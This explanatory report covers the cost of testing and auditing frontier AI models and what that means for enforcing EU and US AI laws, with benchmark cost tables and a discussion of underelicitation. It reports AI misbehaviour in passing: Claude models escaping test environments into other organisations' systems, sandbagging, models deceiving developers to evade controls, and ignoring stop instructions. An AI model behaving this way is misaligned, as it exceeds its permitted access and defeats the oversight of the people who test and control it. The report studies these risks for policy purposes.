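# The cost of testing and auditing frontier AI, and what it means for enforcing AI rules

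## What do frontier AI rules require, and how is a breach found?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union and several American states now have laws on how these companies must manage the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, breaks into computer systems or escapes its developer's control. The laws rely on two kinds of checks, evaluations and audits. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrict it. An audit is an independent check of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims against a standard, using non-public information.

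Testing and auditing both cost money, and both need either the developer's cooperation or the legal authority to proceed without it. If nobody can afford them, a developer can break a rule with little fear of being caught. Cost is therefore an obvious possible explanation for weak enforcement, but there are others. Fines may be too small, the authorities may lack the power to investigate, or the tests may measure the wrong thing.

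### From a duty to a penalty

A simple statutory rule might require a developer to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Getting from that rule to a fine takes four steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

To be enforceable, a rule must first specify which models and capabilities it covers and what counts as release. For example, the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but only if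 that help is "not publicly available". An enforcer may later have to prove that each of these conditions is met. If a model explains a step in growing a pathogen during a test, the result shows little until someone has searched for the same explanation in textbooks and online.

To check the testing duty, an enforcer would want to know whether the developer ran the tests, whether it ran them competently, and whether the results it reported are true of the model. The enforcer can answer the first question from dated records. The second requires a specialist who can read the test logs and recognise poor work. The third probably requires rerunning at least some of the tests, which takes computing power, expert labour and access to the model, ideally before release.

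Evidence sometimes comes unprompted from a whistleblower or the company itself. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Outsiders cannot easily tell how complete such disclosures are. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow even their own safety commitments. These groups are campaigning for mandatory independent audits and have a reason to put the point strongly, but the companies do hold the logs and the unreleased models.

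Evidence can prove a breach only if there is a standard to compare it with. Suppose the records show that a developer spent two days testing a model's knowledge of biology and that the model answered 60% of the hard questions. Without a standard, a regulator can't tell whether two days was enough or whether 60% is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI had published and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The July FRONTIER text has a similar gap. Under it, safety is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. There is no agreed way to calculate this, so a developer accused of a breach could presumably find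 an expert who gets a different answer.

Legislators can require each company to follow a safety plan that the company itself has published. A court then only has to compare the company's conduct with its plan. But this lets the company set its own standard, and it may make promises so vague that they are hard to break.

The last step is the penalty. It requires an authority with jurisdiction over the company, a finding that survives a challenge in court, and a fine or order that matters to the company. How large the fine has to be depends partly on how likely the company is to get caught.

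### The cost of obeying and the cost of checking

Compliance cost is what a developer spends to obey a rule, and verification cost is what anyone spends to find out whether the developer obeyed it. The two can differ greatly for the same duty, though people often combine them as "regulatory burden".

California's frontier AI law forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models. Obeying this rule costs almost nothing, because the company already has its test results and only has to describe them honestly. Checking such a statement is harder. If a developer reports that its model gives no meaningful help to someone planning a biological attack, an outsider who doubts it must either repeat the tests or obtain internal documents that show what the staff believed at the time.

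A duty to hire an outside auditor, by contrast, may be expensive to meet but is easy to check, because a regulator can ask for the contract. The regulator learns little from the contract, however, since it doesn't show whether the developer's safeguards work.

The two costs can overlap. Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit whether it is following its own safety framework. The auditor's fee is both a cost of complying with the auditing duty and a cost of verifying compliance with the framework duty. This kind of arrangement shifts the cost of checking from the taxpayer to the company without reducing it, and it gives the auditor a client who would prefer a favorable finding.

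### Who can do the checking

The developer's own team can examine a model most closely, because its members know the model, have full access and can start testing months before release. But they also work for the company that wants to release it.

Unlike all other assessors, a regulator has the legal power to demand documents and seek penalties. The European Commission is a regulator, and an American state's attorney general plays a similar role when suing under a state AI law. Regulators do not necessarily employ people who can test a model. Governments have mostly placed those people in safety institutes, technical bodies that run evaluations but usually cannot punish anyone. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

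Non-profit evaluators and commercial auditors also test AI models outside government. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, while commercial auditors sell assessments for a fee. Both normally depend on the developer for access, and it is still unsettled who should trust them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worked on AI risk. Lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what auditing involves, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

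### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The EU AI Act gives the authority that checks compliance more power than any other law discussed here. EU legislators added its rules for general-purpose models late. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as a scramble after the arrival of ChatGPT. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act therefore contains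 the simple duty to test almost word for word, although the meaning of "state of the art" is very much open to dispute.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and it can demand documents from providers. If it cannot tell from these whether a provider complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for breaking a duty and for refusing access for an evaluation. Providers pay for their own testing. The Act sets no fee for the Commission's evaluations, so the public budget covers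 them.

California took a lighter approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

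*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents this as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. The provisions for company risk management and disclosure are much better developed than those for verification. SB 53 neither authorizes state officials to test models nor requires developers to hire auditors. An official who doubts a published risk assessment can rely only on the company's documents, any whistleblowers, and whatever the attorney general can obtain through an investigation. Ziosi accepts that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

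The definition of an incident further limits what outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state laws tie critical safety incidents to actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, except where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A near miss inside a company is harder for outsiders to notice than a death or injury, and the developer may have no duty to report it.

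New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill, but amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought it close to SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and a similar duty to publish a framework and follow it. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty, again sought in a suit by the attorney general, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger difference from SB 53 is that New York is setting up an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The amended law provides for large developers to contribute to the office's running costs. Illinois has a similar framework. Massachusetts might go further than any of them. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026)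 describes a provision, passed by the state Senate in July, that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino lists four layers of control in it: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports. The accord had no dates until the White House published some on December 3, which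 Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The accord also has no penalty for a breach; Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

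The federal government sees some models early. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2 asks developers for a month of access before they release a model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the voluntary framework behind these reviews. As long as the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell what standard the reviewers apply.

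| Rule | Who checks | Powers to check | Who pays for checking | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demand documents, test the model, appoint experts | Commission for its own tests; developer for the tests it must run | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Receive reports, investigate, sue; no power to test models | State | $1 million per violation |
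| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Receive filings and reports, investigate, sue | State office, with contributions from large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Auditor that the company hires; board committee | Whatever the company grants | Company | None |

### Three bills before Congress

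Three proposals before Congress are more ambitious, but none has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee those organisations (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model (Targeted News Service, December 3). The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government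 standards before even internal use. Its outline also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency authority would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would require the most work from the government's own testers. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June, a House committee considered authorising $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much money the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

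## What does it cost to test a frontier model?

Testing a frontier model requires paying for inference, which is running the trained model to get answers or actions. Developers usually charge for inference by the token (a piece of text a little shorter than an average word), with a higher rate for output than for input. Some tests also need rented processors, because the task involves training a small model or because the tester runs a downloadable model itself. A model that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, so a careful tester pays for several runs of each task. Most of the other costs are labour. Someone has to write the tasks and the scoring rules, and skilled people have to attempt the same tasks to provide a human baseline. Specialists may also have to judge answers that no program can mark reliably.

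### Why agents cost more than question-and-answer tests

Older tests mostly ask the model a question and mark the answer. A single short question costs perhaps a cent or two on an expensive model today, but testing in bulk can be expensive. When Stanford researchers ran 30 models through a large set of tests called HELM in 2022, the fees and computing came to roughly $100,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

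In an agent evaluation, the model works through many steps, using tools to open files and run commands, and revising its approach when something fails. Every step needs at least one call to the model, and one task can take dozens of steps, according to *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each call usually includes the record of earlier steps, so the tester pays for much of the same text repeatedly. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI scientists (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method), sixty runs on Anthropic's Opus 5 took in 39.4 million tokens and produced only 2.1 million. They cost $248, or $4.14 a run, which is a few hundred times the price of a short question. Runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2.02 each.

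### The published bills, and how old they are

The best-documented costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project based at Princeton University that ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The prices date from September 2025, and the models, which included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now well behind the frontier.

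Costs varied widely around the average. One pass through ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, cost $13 on average, while one through Online Mind2Web, in which an agent operates live websites, averaged over $450. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that combination alone to cost about $20,000, which would have raised their total bill by half.

Much of the variation comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a task. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for scores two percentage points apart. The most expensive run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost $2,829 and scored 28.5%. A different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686, and Hugging Face lists other GAIA runs for as little as $7.80. *Efficient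 Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the $2,829 does not account for the discount developers give for text the model has recently processed.

That paper recalculates the leaderboard's total cost as about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each a full pass through one benchmark. This is a later count of the same project's bills, after more runs had come in, not an independent reproduction as Hugging Face calls it. The paper's more useful figure for a regulator is the median cost of putting one agent through eight of the benchmarks, roughly $800. The leaderboard has kept growing, to 29,923 runs and 54 models in the data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because of the expense.

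*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) costs much more per model. Agents have to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. A 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in fees, and marking it with a second model cost $66, which comes to $9,320 for all 20 papers. Rented processors add a few hundred dollars, and Hugging Face gives the total as about $9,500. These are early-2025 prices for a model that is long out of date. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the marker, puts a full evaluation at about $832. That figure seems to cover only the marking, at around $42 a paper. The same study lists average running costs of between $5 and $55 a paper for the systems it compares. Its own system ran on two cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, so the drop from $400 is partly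 due to the change of model.

Processors account for more of the cost when the agent has to train its own models. One pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 processor-hours. Hugging Face prices these at $2,700, about half of the $5,500 total. *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents try to improve on published research, reports over $300 in model fees and another $360 in processor time.

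None of these figures includes many repeats, which matter because a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Princeton leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. That covers nine models, so a regulator testing one new model would pay about $36,000 if the model's price were average for the group.

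### What testers pay in 2026

Shi and colleagues collected newer prices from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models through the same scaffold. The figures are for a single pass in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
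| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| All five | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

Running a frontier model once through a decent set of agent benchmarks still costs several thousand dollars. The models' ranking by cost changes from one benchmark to the next, which makes it hard to budget for a test in advance.

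Government institutes run fewer tasks but let the agents work for much longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's set of 71 such tasks, each attempted five times under the same limit. At $10 an attempt, the set would cost roughly $3,600 per model.

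AISI's hardest exercises cost more. In "The Last Ones", an agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A 100-million-token run cost around $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July. AISI averaged its results over ten runs, so the inference for one Opus model cost about $850. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the same exercise with the same token limit.

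A much higher figure of $12,500 per attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview has also circulated. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure comes from pricing all 100 million tokens at the model's output rate of $125 per million. Most tokens in an agent run are input, which costs $25 per million, and text the model has already processed usually costs even less. The true bill was probably below $3,000, perhaps far below.

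### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Whether these costs will fall depends on whether the tester wants to reach a given score or test the best available model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, although coding had only 21 data points, too few to rule out that the price did not fall. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Testing the newest model can cost more even when tokens are cheaper. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the newest model uses a hundred times as many tokens to gain a few extra points, testing it costs ten times as much.

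*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an example of falling costs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI warns that part of the general decline in costs may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

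Longer tasks make testing more expensive. Across cyber and software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the need at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. At the price AISI reported for Opus 4.6, a billion tokens cost about $850. A hypothetical test of 50 tasks, with eight attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt, would therefore cost about $340,000. By August 2026, some frontier evaluations already needed hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026).

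Testers could set lower token limits, though a low limit may hide what a model can do. Some of the tokens they pay for may achieve nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR sometimes spent just enough on its tests for a model's performance to level off, and sometimes many times more than that.

The wording of a rule therefore affects the future cost of checking it. If a law requires a check for a fixed dangerous capability, that check should get cheaper every year. The EU AI Act instead requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, which presumably have to include longer tasks as models become able to do them.

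### The people who build and mark the tests

Labour often costs more than model fees, which are easier to count because they are invoiced. Starace and colleagues wrote a marking scheme for each PaperBench paper with one of the paper's original authors, and the schemes contain 8,316 criteria in total. Each scheme took several full days of expert work, spread over weeks of drafting and review. Assuming five days per scheme and an expert who costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the 20 schemes cost about $115,000, roughly twelve times the price of one pass with o1.

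A test builder can spread such a cost over every model later tested, but the test won't stay useful forever. Its solutions may leak into training data, or models may become so good that it no longer distinguishes between them. Building a test also uses inference. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in model fees to build. Existing tests take work to set up too. Before Kapoor and colleagues built common software for their leaderboard, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

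Human baselines are expensive because long tasks take people a long time. For PaperBench, eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time, and the best attempts continued for up to four weeks. The human baseline for METR's RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems with an eight-hour limit, consists of 71 attempts by experts. If every attempt took the full eight hours at $150 an hour, the baseline cost about $85,000. Hugging Face puts the processor time for one pass by an AI agent through the same problems at $140 to $840.

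Specialists are also expensive when they mark the work. A human expert needed tens of hours to mark one PaperBench submission, so at $150 an hour, even 20 hours would cost $3,000. The automated marker did it for $66, although Starace and colleagues say it is less accurate than an expert. Biological and chemical tests may depend on specialists even more, since few people can tell whether a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure would work.

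### Why rare failures are expensive to rule out

The tests discussed so far measure how much a model can do. A regulator may also want to know how often it does something it shouldn't, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes a very large number of trials.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher failure rate the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

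After 300 clean trials, the tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. At the per-trial prices in *DrugTargetWorld*, these would cost about $61,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $124,000 on Opus 5. At $85 each, the price of AISI's network attacks, they would cost more than $2.5 million.

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs some 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The trials also have to be independent and to resemble real use. If a tester runs 30,000 small variations on a single scenario, the result is weak evidence about any other scenario, and writing thousands of really different ones also takes labour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not reporting the length of task that models complete 99% of the time. Doing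 so would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short and would be harder to design and to compare reliably with human performance.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can matter, because an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

An enforcer's task is easier if it only has to disprove a claim. If a developer states that its model never does a certain thing, one well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the claim, however many clean trials came before. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A claim that failures are "rare" is much harder to refute, because a single failure is compatible with it.

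### An example bill

The costs below are for one thorough check of one new model, using existing tests. Every figure in the middle column is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five agent benchmarks | $2,000 each per pass, eight passes | $80,000 |
| PaperBench | $9,500 per pass, eight passes | $76,000 |
| Staff | Six people for six weeks at $300,000 a year each | $208,000 |
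| Total | | $364,000 |

The $2,000 figure is deliberately high. In the June 2026 prices, only one of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark cost more. The PaperBench figure is a year and a half old and could be too high or too low for a current model. The $300,000 figure is meant to cover salary, overheads and equipment.

Staff account for 57% of the total. Running one pass instead of eight would save $136,500, but the test would still cost about $228,000 unless it also needed fewer people. To fit the same work into the month of early access requested in the June executive order, an agency would need eight or nine people instead of six.

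The bill excludes the cost of building new tests, measuring human baselines and trying to rule out rare failures. Adding 30,000 trials to support one claim about one kind of rare failure would bring the total to about $488,000 at the Opus 5 price, or more than $3.3 million at $100 a trial. At the higher price, those trials would account for nearly all of the total.

### Large for whom?

For a leading developer, $364,000 is very little. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. At that rate, the example bill equals about 47 minutes of research computing, and the $3 million test for rare failures equals less than seven hours. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing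 in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so developers already spend heavily on runs that never reach customers.

Smaller companies could also afford the bill. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research computing in one year. The example bill is about 0.25% of that. A developer might reasonably worry more about delay, since holding back a profitable model for six weeks could cost far more than testing it.

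Governments can also afford to test frontier models, but the cost would be large for a small agency. If six companies each released four models a year and an agency gave every model the full check, the total would be about $8.7 million. That would use up most of the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026, leaving little for developing tests or for the centre's other work. The amount is trivial by the AI industry's standards, and the $100 million that Representative Obernolte proposed would cover it eleven times over.

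Universities and small non-profits have more trouble paying for tests. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000, and argues that independent groups are now limited more by money than by technical ability. The Princeton leaderboard skipped its most expensive run even though it had philanthropic funding. It also accepted free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models. Such credits cost a developer little and can cover a large part of an outside tester's bill, but the developer can stop giving them.

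## What does a cheap or rushed test miss?

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the tester's work to get the model to show its full ability. If the tester does too little of this work, the model scores below its real ability, which is called underelicitation. A model that breaks into a simulated computer network has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and budget it had.

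Developers and regulators treat a model's failure on an ability test as evidence that the model is safe. If a company's safety plan requires stronger safeguards above a certain level of ability, the company can release a low-scoring model without them. When a weak test produces the low score, the company saves the cost of both the safeguards and a better test.

### How testers draw out a model's ability

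The cheapest part of a test to improve is the prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type. The model at first gave up, on the grounds that a cipher studied so thoroughly had nothing easy left to find. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. Instead, a researcher told the model that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After that message and a few more like it, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

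A tester in a hurry may also leave out tools, because setting them up safely takes engineering time. A model that cannot run code cannot check whether its attack on a program works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs and planners when it had a place to run code while playing puzzle games. The tester may leave out the scaffold for the same reason, though it controls, among other things, what the model remembers from one step to the next.

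The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, a tester who tries five times has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one. Feedback between attempts can help further. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within a run, which raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on all five benchmarks where they studied this. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they didn't. Hackers often learn quickly whether a break-in worked, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait much longer to find out.

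Testers also set a token budget, the amount of text a model may process before the run stops. Finally, they can fine-tune the model (train it further), either on examples of the task or to stop it refusing. Fine-tuning takes more expertise than the other steps and more access than many outsiders have. Without it, a test of dangerous knowledge may measure only how often the model refuses to answer. This gap is serious if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with the skill can then remove the refusals.

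McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier work, published in 2024 by METR and AISI, on how much tailored scaffolds and extra elicitation can change the same model's score on the same benchmark. Their own study used one simple scaffold, so they describe its results as a lower bound. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among his worries about OpenAI's newest model.

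### One model, two setups

The clearest recent example of underelicitation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tests every developer's models with the same simple scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's low score to its memory. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the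 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since tested newer models itself with both the standard and adapted setups and found even larger gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores for the last three models below. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

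| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of setup changes which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup but loses by two on the adapted one.

GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the standard setup than on the adapted one, even though the standard setup cost more to run. Its best standard result cost about $26,000 and its best adapted result about $19,000. The standard setup does save labour, because testers don't have to learn each developer's software and adapt the test to it. More reasoning did not close the gap in scores, since the adapted setup with reasoning turned off still scored 96.7%, far above the standard setup at maximum effort.

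ARC Prize sensibly keeps the standard setup to compare models on equal terms, and it now reports both scores. But a safety test should show what people can do with the model, and OpenAI's customers already have the better settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI investigated because the low score made its product look bad. A company whose model does poorly on a test of weapons knowledge has no such incentive to look for a fault in the scaffold.

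### What longer runs reveal

AISI has studied token budgets more thoroughly than anyone else cited here, mainly on hacking tasks. In its March tests with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Its later *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the best models have a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

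A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the ones a regulator most wants to know about. It also hides some of the progress between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates about 60% faster progress at the higher limit. An agency that keeps its old limit to save money or to keep its results comparable will underestimate new models by more each year.

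Success on these tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

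Outside hacking, the gains vary greatly. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits on five other benchmarks well above the usual levels and averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
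| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
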